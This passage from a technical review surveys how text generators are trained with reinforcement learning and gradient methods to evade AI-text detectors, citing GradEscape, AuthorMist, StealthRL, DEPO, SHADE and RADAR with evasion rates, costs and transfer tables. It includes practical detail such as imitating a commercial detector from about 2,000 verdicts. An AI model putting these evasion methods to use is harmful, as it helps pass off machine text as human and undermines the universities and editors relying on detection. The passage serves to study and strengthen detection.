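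The two scores show what type of fault a text has, but not where it is. Cho and colleagues average the scores of all neighbouring sentence pairs and give the generator the result only at the end, so in a text with 25 pairs, one bad transition accounts for only a twenty-fifth of the average. They already had a score for each pair, so they could have rewarded each one separately. They also trained their networks on mismatched and shuffled human text, so the scores measure whether sentences fit together, which current language models rarely get wrong, rather than whether a machine wrote them.

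Some detectors already produce local scores, such as GPTZero's probability for each sentence. In the toy model, if each token receives only the score of its own passage, the number of outputs needed depends on the length of the passage instead of the whole text. Dividing a 10,000-token report into 500-token passages reduces the number of outputs needed from about 10,000 to about 500. The generator still learns nothing about patterns that appear only when passages are compared, and it gets no credit for an early choice that improves a later passage. Each local score is also less reliable because it is based on less text.

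### Using the detector's internals

A neural detector computes its score from many internal features. LeakGAN, introduced by Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017) in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, gives the generator access to these features. After each word, one part of the generator, the manager, reads the features of the text so far and sets a direction in which they should move over the next four words. Another part, the worker, chooses the words and earns a reward for moving the features in that direction. One experiment used 1,720 features, which gave the generator far more information than a single score.

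Guo and colleagues tested LeakGAN on an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew. They measured how improbable each system's output was in that language, so lower scores are better.

| Length in tokens | SeqGAN | LeakGAN | Real sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.74 | 7.04 | 5.75 |
| 40 | 10.31 | 7.19 | 4.07 |

LeakGAN's lead over SeqGAN nearly doubled when the text length doubled, as expected from richer feedback. However, LeakGAN was already ahead before adversarial training began, so some of its lead came from the generator's design. It also still used completions to estimate the value of the manager's goals. Another drawback for evasion is that the generator needs the detector's features whenever it writes, even after training.

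GradEscape, from Meng and colleagues, uses the detector only during training. A neural detector starts by replacing each token $v$ with a list of numbers, $e(v)$. Instead of committing to one token, GradEscape gives the detector a weighted average at each position:

$$\tilde e_t=\sum_v p_t(v)\,e(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability the generator gives to token $v$ at position $t$. If it gives "furthermore" 60% and "also" 40%, the detector receives a mixture of the two in those proportions. The mixture changes smoothly with the probabilities, so backpropagation can compute how the detector's score would change if any token at any position were slightly more probable, including tokens the generator would rarely choose. This takes a single pass and avoids the sampling noise of a policy gradient.

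The generator in this case is a small rewriting model. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{wording}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{meaning}}+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,\mathcal L_{\text{detector}}$$

The terms penalise departures from the source's wording, changes in its meaning, and a high probability of machine authorship. The detector's weights stay fixed, and the training texts are all machine-written.

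Meng and colleagues tested GradEscape against three trained classifiers on four collections of text. Before the attack, fewer than 2% of machine texts escaped detection. When rewrites had to overlap heavily with the source, their 139-million-parameter rewriter evaded detection more often than four earlier methods in most comparisons, including an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser. It had to change only a few words in fake news articles, but it often had to change the entire style of answers to questions. The classifiers were research models, most of them much weaker than current commercial products.

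A gradient is exact only for small changes to the mixture. The finished text must contain one real token at each position, so its score can differ from the mixture's. The gradient shows how to improve the wording of the current text, but not how an essay with a different plan would score. A trainer still has to sample and compare different plans.

The method requires the detector's weights, because backpropagation has to pass through every layer of the detector, and a website that returns only a score doesn't give access to those layers. A trainer without the weights has to submit texts to the detector and train a substitute on its answers. Meng and colleagues found that 2,000 verdicts, without any probabilities, were enough to reach about 90% of the evasion rate they achieved with full access. The detectors they imitated had been trained on only about 12,000 texts each, so they were probably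 much easier to imitate than a product trained on millions. GradEscape evaded two commercial services 62% of the time on average, though one has since adopted a stronger detector.

### Dividing up the final score

Many methods from 2026 require no additional information from the detector. They take the single advantage $A$ of an output and divide it unevenly among the tokens:

$$A_t=A\,w_t$$

The weights $w_t$ usually average 1, so the total credit stays the same. *ARCA* (2026) computes them from quantities the model already produced while writing. Other methods use attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) gives extra credit to the tokens through which most information reaches the answer, which requires one more pass through the model.

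Such weights can be useful even if they don't show which tokens caused the reward. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) uses the concentration of attention to decide how much of the later reward to pass back at each token, but states that this measure does not identify the token that earned the reward.

Weights that are never negative also leave part of the original problem unsolved. Suppose the best of the four rewrites in the earlier example, which has an advantage of +1.67, gets a weight of 1.8 on its unusual memory and 0.2 on its harmful "In conclusion" ending. The advantages become +3.0 and +0.33, so training still makes the ending more likely, only more slowly. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) discusses a signed alternative that would penalise tokens with a negative influence. Its main method divides each step's reward among the tokens according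 to their estimated influence, but also gives every token in the step an equal amount to limit the damage from wrong estimates.

Wrong estimates of each token's contribution can be worse than giving every token an equal share of the reward. If half the tokens get a weight of 1.8 and the other half 0.2, and the weights are unrelated to the tokens' real effects, the average signal stays the same but the variance rises by about 64%. *SHAPE* (2026) similarly warns that adjusting a final reward token by token often amplifies its variance. Its method estimates an advantage for each segment of a solution, then adjusts the shares within the segment.

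None of this work concerns text detectors. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* and *SHAPE* deal with reasoning tasks, and all 56 core methods in Zhang's survey address reasoning, agents or groups of agents. There is good reason to doubt that attention-based weights would work as well for evasion. In a mathematics problem, the model computes the answer from its own earlier steps, so its attention is evidence of which steps mattered. An essay's score comes from the detector, a separate model, and the generator's attention contains no information about what the detector responds to. The detector's own attention might be more useful, but reading it requires access to the detector's weights.

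Comparing outputs is more promising because it uses the detector's scores. If two rewrites differ only in their last paragraph, any difference in score must come from that paragraph or from how it fits the rest. But independently sampled rewrites differ almost everywhere, so the trainer has to create such pairs and use extra detector calls to score them. *MemCalib* (2026) uses counterfactual signals to assign credit when agents draw on stored memories, and splits credit equally when it has no such signal.

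Redistribution may help more with the other part of an evading generator's reward, which measures how similar its text is to the source. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) uses several rewards and divides each one among the tokens relevant to it. It tests this method on writing database queries. If BERTScore measures the similarity, a trainer could apply the penalty for a swapped name mainly to that name.

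### What a detection service gives away

The operator of a detection service decides how much of this feedback a trainer can get. A numeric score gives the trainer more information than a verdict alone, and highlighted passages make a long report almost as easy to learn from as a short one. If queries are free and unlimited, the trainer can afford to score completions and has plenty of time to build a copy of the detector.

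Honest users need the same information. A university needs a numeric score to set its own threshold for the false positive rate it is willing to accept, and a student whose essay is flagged needs highlighted passages to know which part to defend. Limits on queries would also hinder audits like the one by Jabarian and Imas, and repeated checks like those deBoer ran on his own essay.

Hiding the decimals makes it harder to train directly on a detector's score, but it doesn't prevent copying. Meng and colleagues built their copies from verdicts alone, and a copy provides decimals, gradients and unlimited queries. Limiting queries hinders copying more directly, but a single user allowed 20 queries a day could still collect 2,000 verdicts in 100 days, and the same limit would make the detector unusable for an admissions office with several thousand essays to check. Meng and colleagues paid about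 $10 for 2,000 queries to one of the commercial services.

Adding random noise to the scores is no better. In the toy model with 500 positions, the number of tells already varies between outputs with a standard deviation of about 11. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 would increase the number of outputs the generator needs by only about 20%, because training averages over many outputs, while a writer who submits one essay gets the full error.

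Meng and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't depend on secrecy. A language model paraphrases every text before the detector reads it, in training and in use, which removes small changes in wording and puts a discrete step back in the path of the gradient. The evasion rate fell below 20% on news and, with one exception, below 10% on the other three collections. But the paraphrasing also removed evidence that a person had written the text. The false positive rate rose from 0.6% to 10% on answers to questions and from 14.8% to 64.3% on news, both too high for an operator who cares about false accusations.

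Retraining the detector on 200 evasive texts from one GradEscape rewriter of news articles cut that rewriter's evasion rate to 11%, but another GradEscape rewriter still evaded the retrained detector 71% of the time.

An operator can also show different users different amounts of detail, such as highlighted passages for universities under contract and only a verdict for anonymous visitors. A student accused of using AI would then have to rely on the university to share the evidence.

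## Experiments against a detector that does not change

In most published experiments on evasion, researchers freeze a detector, give the generator only one score for each whole text, and count how many of its new texts escape detection. The results show how well a generator can learn to evade detection from a single score per text, at least on short texts.

### Early experiments with tweets and web text

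In an early experiment, reported in *How well can machine-generated texts be identified* (2024), Schneider, Steuber and colleagues trained four generators, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, to write tweets. For each generator, they trained a classifier based on BERT, the predecessor of RoBERTa, to detect its tweets. The classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95. F1 combines the share of machine texts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. They then rewarded each generator for tweets that its classifier labelled human, and F1 fell to between 0.004 and 0.15. In a further run on news articles, it fell from 0.96 to 0.17.

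The generators found shortcuts so readily that Schneider and colleagues added eleven hand-written rules. One limited emojis, another required a minimum of grammatical acceptability, and a text that broke any rule received a penalty instead of the detector's score. Without the rules, training produced texts such as "Something for Administrator930 Macy's Displays! RIP Family Members". Two rules applied to whole batches, allowing no more than 10% of the tweets to start with the same word and no more than 10% to start with a number. The toy model predicts that a generator trained on a single score will learn such habits fastest, since a generator that once passes by opening with a number can do the same in every tweet. When the grammar rule was too strict, the generator received no positive rewards and training failed.

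Nicks and colleagues used DPO to train a larger generator, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Given the first eight tokens of a web page, the model wrote about 120 more. Training against OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector cut the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63. The generator's perplexity on human web text rose only from 8.7 to 9.0, so it remained almost as good a language model. With a weaker constraint, the AUROC fell to 0.30, which is worse than guessing. Training on 10,000 detector scores was enough for a clear effect, and Nicks and colleagues estimated that this many commercial queries would cost under $150.

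They also trained the chat version of Llama-2 to write essays of about 250 tokens, and the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.26. They trained another copy only on ChatGPT's answers to general instructions, ranked by the same detector, and the AUROC on its essays was 0.43. Most of the drop therefore carried over to essays, even though this copy had not been specifically trained to write them.

### Four systems from 2025 and 2026

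Later researchers switched to GRPO, and three of the four systems below rewrite existing machine text.

| System | Generator | Detector in the reward | Protection for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthorMist | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | One of six, four of them commercial | Weak KL penalty |
| StealthRL | Qwen3, 4 billion, with LoRA | OpenAI's RoBERTa and Fast-DetectGPT together | KL penalty and a small similarity reward |
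| DEPO | Qwen3, 4 billion, with LoRA | MAGE or RADAR | KL penalty and a floor on average similarity |
| SHADE | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | A RoBERTa classifier | KL penalty |

David and Gervais trained six versions of AuthorMist, each against a different detector, and tested them on 300 human news texts that large language models had paraphrased. GPTZero missed 4% of the paraphrases at first, and 92% after the version trained against it rewrote them. For Originality, another commercial detector, the rate rose from 0% to 94%.

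These figures include the benefit of using the detectors to select outputs at test time. AuthorMist writes eight versions of each passage and keeps the one with the lowest detector score. Tommasel and Rodriguez measured how much such selection can matter for their system, SHADE. It evaded its training detector on 98.5% of 66 test texts, compared with 1.5% before training, but it had up to ten attempts at each text. With a single attempt, it succeeded on 59.1%. A weaker version succeeded on 30.3% with one attempt and 80.3% with ten. If each of the weaker version's attempts had an independent 30.3% chance of success, ten would have been enough 97% of the time, so some prompts evidently stayed difficult across repeated attempts.

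StealthRL, from Ranganath and Ramesh, writes one version of each text and uses no detector at test time. At a false positive rate of 1%, RoBERTa detected 20% of the original machine texts and Fast-DetectGPT detected 39%, but each detected only 0.2% of the rewrites.

DEPO, the constrained method of Wang and colleagues, uses MAGE as its main training detector. MAGE is a classifier released with a collection of test texts of the same name. At the detector's usual threshold, the share of machine texts that escaped detection rose from 0.7% to 72.5%, while average similarity stayed above the floor of 0.85.

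### How long the texts were

None of these studies trained a generator on documents of thousands of tokens.

| Study | Text length | Did it test the effect of length? |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | Tweets, plus one run on news | No |
| Nicks and colleagues | About 120 tokens; 250 for essays; 250–500 for stories | Yes, 120 against 250 tokens |
| David and Gervais | 100–500 words in training, in pieces of up to 512 tokens when rewriting | No |
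| Ranganath and Ramesh | 100–500 tokens | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 100–500 tokens, plus a test on longer peer reviews | No |
| Tommasel and Rodriguez | Up to 1,000 tokens | No |

Tommasel and Rodriguez have the longest texts in the table. Their generator wrote 551 words on average before training, or nearly 800 tokens. In the toy model with a separate decision at every token, going from 120 to 800 tokens would require almost seven times as many outputs. We can't look for that effect by comparing the studies, because they also differ in generator, detector, algorithm and test.

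In the only direct test, Nicks and colleagues trained Llama-2 against RoBERTa-large on passages of about 120 tokens, then had Llama-2 write passages of about 250 tokens.

| AUROC of RoBERTa-large | 120 tokens | 250 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| After training | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Nicks and colleagues conclude that length has little effect on detection once a generator has learned to evade, but their figures also fit the square-root rule for adding up evidence. Under that rule, doubling the length should raise the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 before training and from 0.63 to 0.68 after it. The detector gained almost that much in both cases. Training reduced $\delta$, the average difference per token, from about 0.13 to 0.04. With a third of the difference per token, a detector needs about nine times as much text to reach the same AUROC.

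If the rule continued to hold, the AUROC against the trained generator would be 0.83 at 1,000 tokens and 0.98 at 5,000. These figures probably overstate the detector's performance, because tokens in one document aren't independent and a RoBERTa model reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Still, a detector that misses the generator's text in a single paragraph may well catch it in a whole report.

In this test, a generator trained on short passages wrote longer ones. The test doesn't show what would happen with long training texts, where credit assignment should make learning harder. None of the six studies tests the claim that long documents protect a detector in this way.

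Wang and colleagues come closest to a test on long documents. They trained DEPO on texts of 100 to 500 tokens, then applied it to 640 considerably longer machine-written peer reviews of conference papers. The share of reviews that escaped the MAGE detector rose from 9% to 94%. However, the settings cap each rewrite at 512 tokens, so long reviews may have lost their endings. A version of the generator trained only to preserve the text scored 0.99 for similarity on the other collections but 0.91 on the reviews, which would be consistent with truncation. DEPO scored 0.825 on the reviews, below its similarity floor.

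AuthorMist avoids the problem of length by splitting a document into pieces of up to 512 tokens and rewriting each one separately, which limits how many choices share a score. This also leaves the order of the argument and any repetition between distant sections unchanged. A detector that compares sections could still use those patterns, but none of the studies tested one designed to do so.

### What the generators learned

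The small number of samples per text suggests that the generators learned habits that apply to many texts. In their main experiments, Nicks and colleagues compared only two continuations of each prompt. StealthRL and DEPO generated 24 rewrites of each source text during training, eight in each of three passes. In the toy model, it would take about 500 rewrites of a single text to find which of 500 independent choices got it detected.

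SHADE offers the most detailed picture of such lessons, because Tommasel and Rodriguez measured its style before and after training.

| Average per text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 551 | 374 |
| Sentences | 22.4 | 13.8 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.478 | 0.414 |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 41.9 | 52.7 |
| Repetition of three-word sequences | 0.043 | 0.106 |

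Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the generator evades detection mainly by simplifying its language. Its words became simpler, but its average sentence grew slightly, from about 25 words to 27. The share of distinct words understates the loss of vocabulary, because shorter texts normally have a higher share. The score rose quickly in the first passes through the training data. After about five passes, the texts became much shorter and the generator's choices much more predictable, as if it had settled on one style that worked.

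These results are consistent with a single habit that affects many tokens, in which case a few scores are enough to show which way to adjust the generator. Repetition alone doesn't explain the result, because a version of SHADE with a stronger KL penalty repeated three-word sequences twice as often as the best version but evaded the detector less often.

Commercial humanizers may change text in a similar way. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) compared 2,568 texts before and after a humanizer rewrote them. The share of long words fell from 18% to 14%, and the share of distinct words fell from 70% to 61%. Part of the drop in distinct words is probably due to length, since the average text grew from 180 to 229 words. The maker doesn't disclose how the humanizer works, so its resemblance to SHADE is not evidence that it uses reinforcement learning.

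Training against other detectors encouraged different writing habits. AuthorMist's rewrites had higher perplexity than the original machine texts, which moved them towards the human range and sometimes far beyond it. David and Gervais consider this added unpredictability a key reason for the system's success.

Wang and colleagues trained a generator on the MAGE detector's score alone, and it appears to have learned to add extra punctuation. In their example, the source text is a news item about the rower Emma Twigg, whom a celebrity had wrongly congratulated on an Olympic gold medal. The generator's rewrite ends with the statement that she had "finished 20th, not won, gold", and the detector gave it a human-likeness score of 1.000. A second version of the generator, trained with a small weight on similarity, also scattered dashes and commas through the passage and got the same score. One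 example can't establish a general pattern, but extra commas are easy to add to any text, and a generator could easily learn to add them from a single score.

None of these changes involves how a document is organized. The researchers mostly measured wording, readability and repetition, so they could have missed a change in structure. The three rewriting systems were also unlikely to change the structure, because their task was to keep the content of an existing text.

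### Does a small adapter learn less?

SHADE seems to contradict the expectation that, if the generator is learning a simple habit, a small change to its weights should be enough. Tommasel and Rodriguez compared training all the weights with training a LoRA adapter, at several strengths of the KL penalty. The figures are the shares of texts that escaped detection within ten attempts.

| KL penalty | All weights | LoRA |
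|---|---|---|
| None | Repeated tokens | 80.3% |
| 0.05 | 98.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.10 | 80.3% | 0% |

Tommasel and Rodriguez infer that an adapter lacks the capacity to fool the detector while staying close to the original model. But StealthRL and DEPO both learned to evade their training detectors using LoRA adapters, with KL penalties of 0.05 and 0.04 respectively, so using an adapter can't by itself be the obstacle.

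The training curves for SHADE suggest a different explanation. With a penalty, the LoRA versions stayed very close to the original model throughout, so they may simply have moved too slowly. Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full training does, and the SHADE paper reports neither the learning rates nor the adapter size. The tasks also differ, since SHADE writes from a prompt, whereas StealthRL and DEPO start from a finished text and may need to change less.

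### Transfer to other detectors

A trainer often can't query the detector that will judge the final text, so it matters whether a generator trained to evade one detector also evades others. AuthorMist provides the fullest comparison. Each row of the table shows results for a version trained against one detector, and the figures are the shares of texts that four commercial detectors missed.

| Trained against | GPTZero | Originality | Sapling | Winston |
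|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original texts) | 4% | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| GPTZero | 92% | 44% | 99% | 100% |
| Originality | 84% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Sapling | 41% | 8% | 98% | 99% |
| Winston | 86% | 68% | 97% | 100% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 2% | 0% | 2% | 12% |

Training against Originality worked almost everywhere, while training against OpenAI's old detector gave practically no gain against these four. It did help against Hello SimpleAI, an open detector, which missed 82% of the rewrites compared with 50% of the original texts. OpenAI's detector had missed all of the original machine texts, so its scores gave the generator little to learn from. Its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.77 during the training meant to defeat it. In earlier experiments by Nicks and colleagues, however, when OpenAI's detector could still recognise much of the generator's text, training against it cut Originality's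 AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69.

Nicks and colleagues also noticed that training transferred better when the detector was harder to beat. A generator trained against a simple log-probability detector brought that detector's AUROC down to 0.32, but the median across six open detectors was still 0.74. Training against RoBERTa-large brought its AUROC down only to 0.63, but the median was lower, at 0.65. A plausible reason is that a weak detector depends on one feature of the text, which the generator can change without affecting the features that other detectors use. The pattern comes from only a few generators, and DetectGPT is an exception. It was easier to beat than RoBERTa-large, with an AUROC of 0.47 after training, but training against it gave the lowest median of all, 0.53.

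Some of the apparent transfer is an effect of rewriting in general. Wang and colleagues included ordinary paraphrases by the untrained model, so this effect can be separated from actual transfer. The figures are the shares of texts that escaped detection.

| Detector | Original | Ordinary paraphrase | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE (used in training) | 1% | 3% | 73% |
| RoBERTa | 32% | 47% | 58% |
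| RADAR | 28% | 26% | 36% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 92% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 91% |

DEPO gained 70 percentage points over an ordinary paraphrase against the detector used in training, and between 10 and 18 points against the other four. Wang and colleagues trained a second generator against RADAR on a different collection of texts. On that collection, 19% of the second generator's rewrites escaped MAGE, compared with 86% for the generator trained on MAGE's scores. They conclude that the detector used for the reward largely determines which detector the attack evades best.

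StealthRL held two detectors out of training, and both did much worse on its output. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of machine texts detected fell from 37% to 0.2% for Binoculars and from 84% to 9% for MAGE. The drop for Binoculars is partly expected, because it measures how predictable the text is to a language model, and so does Fast-DetectGPT, which was in the reward. The drop for MAGE is better evidence of transfer between different kinds of detector.

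StealthRL succeeded against four detectors but made text easier for a fifth, RADAR, to detect. When Wang and colleagues tested its rewrites on RADAR, only 1% evaded detection, compared with 28% of the original texts.

Tommasel and Rodriguez entered two versions of SHADE in a competition against unfamiliar detectors built by other teams. One version had evaded the training detector in 98.5% of texts, the other in 80.3%. The two versions came sixth and seventh, in the middle of the ranking, with nearly equal scores of 0.320 and 0.338 (lower is better). Most of the stronger version's advantage therefore applied only to the detector it had trained against.

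### The choice of threshold

The share of texts that escape detection depends heavily on the threshold, and the studies don't all choose it in the same way. David and Gervais count a text as a success if the detector labels it human. By that measure, the version of AuthorMist trained against GPTZero succeeded 92% of the time, but GPTZero's AUROC was still 0.79. Most of the rewrites scored below the threshold, but their scores still tended to be higher than those of human text. A lower threshold would let GPTZero catch more of the rewrites, but it would also flag more human text as AI-generated.

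In one extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on peer reviews from earlier years and applied it to DEPO's rewrites of later ones. The share of machine reviews that the detector missed at the usual threshold rose from 3% to 41%, but the AUROC remained about 0.99. Almost every machine review still scored higher than almost every human one, so a new threshold would have caught nearly all the machine reviews. Training the detector on the relevant kind of writing was a good defence in this test.

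A strict limit on false positives makes evasion look easier. Nicks and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, to write stories that evade the Originality detector.

| Generator | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.94 | 89% |
| After one round | 0.85 | 32% |
| After two rounds | 0.71 | 23% |

After one round, the detector's AUROC was still a respectable 0.85, but it caught almost two-thirds fewer texts than before. The MAGE detector's performance on StealthRL's output also depends on how it is measured. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 2% of the rewrites escaped at the detector's usual threshold and 79% escaped at the threshold that gives 1% false positives. None of the studies measured evasion at false-positive rates below 1%, although a university that checks thousands of essays may need a much lower rate.

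A very low AUROC is also weaker evidence of evasion than it seems. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.055 on StealthRL's rewrites, so it nearly always ranked them as more human than real human texts. Anyone who knew this could reverse the rule and flag texts that look too human, which would give an AUROC of 0.945. For this reason, Wang and colleagues measure how far the AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction. StealthRL's rewrites had overshot, with a perplexity of 149 compared with 27 for the original machine texts, and a second detector that looked for unusually improbable prose might have caught them.

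The detectors in these tests were also weaker than they could have been. StealthRL and DEPO both tested against a lightweight version of Binoculars built on two small GPT-2 models, which caught only 37% of unmodified machine-generated texts in StealthRL's test. Three of StealthRL's four detectors caught less than 40% before any attack.

### Loss of meaning and quality

StealthRL's rewrites had low detection rates but preserved meaning poorly. Ranganath and Ramesh used a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. They took the probability that the source implied the rewrite and the probability that the rewrite implied the source, and kept the lower of the two. This score averaged 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases and 0.32 for StealthRL's. Another model rated StealthRL's writing 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases. The reward measured meaning only by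 the similarity of whole-text embeddings, which was still 0.90.

A generator can get such figures by dropping content, as in the example of the Olympic rower. StealthRL kept the first sentence, about her trip to Rio and her 20th place, but dropped the mistaken congratulations that were the point of the story. In tests by Wang and colleagues, StealthRL's average BERTScore was 0.61, far below the 0.85 that an ordinary paraphrase reached.

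Quality also varied between StealthRL's own tests. The perplexity was 32 and the quality rating 4.1 on the smaller set of texts that Ranganath and Ramesh used to choose the final model, but 149 and 2.5 on the full test set. They caution against comparing the two tests directly, but such a large gap leaves some doubt about how the generator normally behaves.

A model trained against a detector can preserve the meaning of the text it rewrites. A judge model rated DEPO's rewrites 4.94 out of 5 for equivalence to the source, compared with 4.96 for ordinary paraphrases. Even the version trained on the detector's score alone received 4.89. Wang and colleagues also varied the minimum similarity required.

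| Floor | Similarity reached | Human-likeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.811 | 0.867 |
| 0.85 | 0.858 | 0.707 |
| 0.90 | 0.909 | 0.019 |

At the strictest floor, 0.90, evasion practically disappeared because the generator had too little freedom left to change its style. An ordinary paraphrase scores only about 0.85 on this measure, so the floor rules out much harmless rewording along with changes of meaning. The result therefore doesn't show that faithful rewrites can't evade the detector.

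AuthorMist's similarity scores were above 0.94, but they come from whole-text embeddings, which change little when a rewrite swaps a name or reverses a relationship. In AuthorMist's version of the rowing story, the athlete "came in twenty place in finals". A detector may rate text with such slips as human, but a teacher or editor would probably notice them.

Only Nicks and colleagues asked people to judge the results. Evaluators compared 182 pairs of passages, one from the original Llama-2 and one from a version trained against Originality, and preferred the original model's passage 61% of the time. In a similar comparison, GPT-4 slightly preferred a trained generator, but that generator was trained against RoBERTa-large. This difference is a reason to be cautious about the later studies, which rely on automatic measures and on language models as judges.

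### Commercial detectors

Only two of the six studies, one by Nicks and colleagues and one by David and Gervais, included commercial detectors. Both used GPTZero, Originality, Sapling and Winston, and the companies have since updated these products. The GPTZero results from Nicks and colleagues are also hard to interpret, because they report its AUROC against the generator trained to evade it as 0.57 in one table and 0.16 in another, for what appears to be the same model.

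GPTZero and Winston had little accuracy to lose in those experiments, because their AUROCs on untouched Llama-2 text were 0.57 and 0.53, close to guessing. The generator was a base model, and commercial detectors still have trouble with text from such models. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram often classify it as overwhelmingly human.

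None of the six studies trained a generator against Pangram or tested one on it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* gives the best hint of how Pangram might fare, because it tested the detector on text rewritten by a humanizer. On the rewritten texts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram's average score was 0.03 to 0.04, where 1 means certainly machine-written. The rank correlation between its scores and GPTZero's fell from 0.74 to 0.19. Some form of rewriting can therefore defeat a strong commercial detector on texts of about 200 words. It is not known whether reinforcement learning on a single score could do the same, or at what length it would fail.

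## Experiments in which the detector learns too

The generators in the previous section all trained against a frozen detector. In practice, a detector's developer can collect evasive texts and retrain the detector, and the generator's developer can then train against the new version. Some researchers have reproduced this exchange in a single experiment by updating both models in turn. SeqGAN and other generative adversarial networks (GANs) already did this, giving the generator and the detector opposite goals.

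### The two-player objective

Let $D_\phi(x)$ be the probability that a detector with weights $\phi$ gives to a person having written the text $x$. The standard objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{human}}\bigl[\log D_\phi(x)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\log\bigl(1-D_\phi(y)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The detector learns to raise this quantity by giving human texts high scores and generated texts low ones, while the generator learns to lower it by producing texts that score higher.

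For any given generator, the best possible detector has a simple form. If people write a text with probability $p_h$ and the generator writes it with probability $p_g$, the text's score is

$$D^*=\frac{p_h}{p_h+p_g}$$

Suppose 1% of human essays and 3% of generated ones open in a grandmother's kitchen, and the two groups are otherwise identical. An essay with that opening scores 0.25. The generator's average score against this detector is the sum of $p_g\,p_h/(p_g+p_h)$ over all texts. It can't exceed 1/2, because $ab/(a+b)$ is at most $(a+b)/4$. It reaches 1/2 only if the generator writes every text exactly as often as people do.

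A detector that keeps learning is a much harder target than a frozen one. A generator with no other constraint gets the highest average score from a frozen detector by repeating its single best text, but a detector that keeps learning soon treats that text as a sign of AI-generated writing.

### One round of training

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, trained a paraphraser and a detector together in order to get a better detector. They started with 160,000 human web documents. A frozen language model read the first 30 tokens of each document and wrote its own continuation, with a limit of 200 tokens. Each round of training then has five steps:

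1. The software draws some human documents and the machine-written counterpart of each.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the machine texts.
3. The detector scores each rewrite, and its probability that a person wrote the text becomes the reward.
4. The software updates the paraphraser with PPO while the detector stays fixed.
5. The software updates the detector on the human documents, the original machine texts and the rewrites, while the paraphraser stays fixed.

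In the last step, the detector's loss is

$$\mathcal L_D=-\mathbb{E}[\log D(x_h)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(x_m))]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(x_p))]$$

where $x_h$ is a human document, $x_m$ its machine counterpart and $x_p$ the paraphrase. With $\lambda=1/2$, the two machine versions together count as much as the human one.

The paraphraser still gets only one number for a whole rewrite. Its training includes a small bonus for varied output but no term for preserving meaning.

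### Why the two sides may never settle

The generator and detector can keep repeating the same cycle of changes, even if the detector is the best possible one after every change to the generator. Suppose half of all human essays open with a memory and half with a question. In the table, the generator responds to each new detector by switching entirely to the opening with the higher score.

| Round | Generated essays opening with a memory | Score of a memory | Score of a question |
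|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.33 |

If the generator instead moves by ten percentage points per round, it goes from 90% to 50% in four rounds and stops there, because both openings then score 0.50. Small updates therefore matter more than they do against a frozen detector. *A survey on text generation using generative adversarial networks* (2022) similarly argues that the changing detector gives the generator noisy gradients, so training needs a method such as PPO that limits each update.

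A changing detector also makes old evidence less useful. Hu and colleagues collected 256 sets of texts before each pair of updates. In the earlier toy model with a separate decision at every token, a 200-token text needs about 200 outputs to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, so one version of the detector would be enough. For a 700-token essay, the outputs would span almost three versions. A habit that appears in one essay out of a hundred needs about 70,000 outputs in the toy model. Those would span more than 270 versions, and the detector might weigh the habit quite differently by the end. Habits that affect the whole text need only a few outputs, so the generator can unlearn them before the detector changes much.

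The generator and detector must also be fairly evenly matched. If the detector is too strong, it scores nearly every output close to zero, with only tiny differences between them. If it is too weak, its scores carry little information about human writing. In a GAN, the trainer can control this balance by training one side more or less, which isn't possible in most experiments with a finished detector.

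Wu, Li and Yu (*TextGAIL*, 2020) found that an ordinary detector's loss quickly flattened once it had learned to separate real from generated text. Their detector therefore compares a human text with a generated one for the same prompt and estimates which is more realistic. If the human text's raw score is $s_h$ and the generated text's is $s_g$, the generator's reward is $\sigma(s_g-s_h)$. A generated text with a raw score of −6 would get a probability of 0.002 on its own, but 0.12 when compared with a human text that scored −4. The comparison doesn't help if the detector confidently recognises the human text, because $s_h$ is then high and the gap between the scores is even larger.

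### Adversarial text generation up to 2020

Early language GANs, unlike today's humanizers, were meant to produce better text and avoid exposure bias, a weakness of likelihood training. In likelihood training, a model learns to predict each next token from the human text before it. When the model generates text, it predicts from its own output instead, so one odd word can lead to a context that never occurred in training. A GAN's generator trains on its own output, which should prevent this problem.

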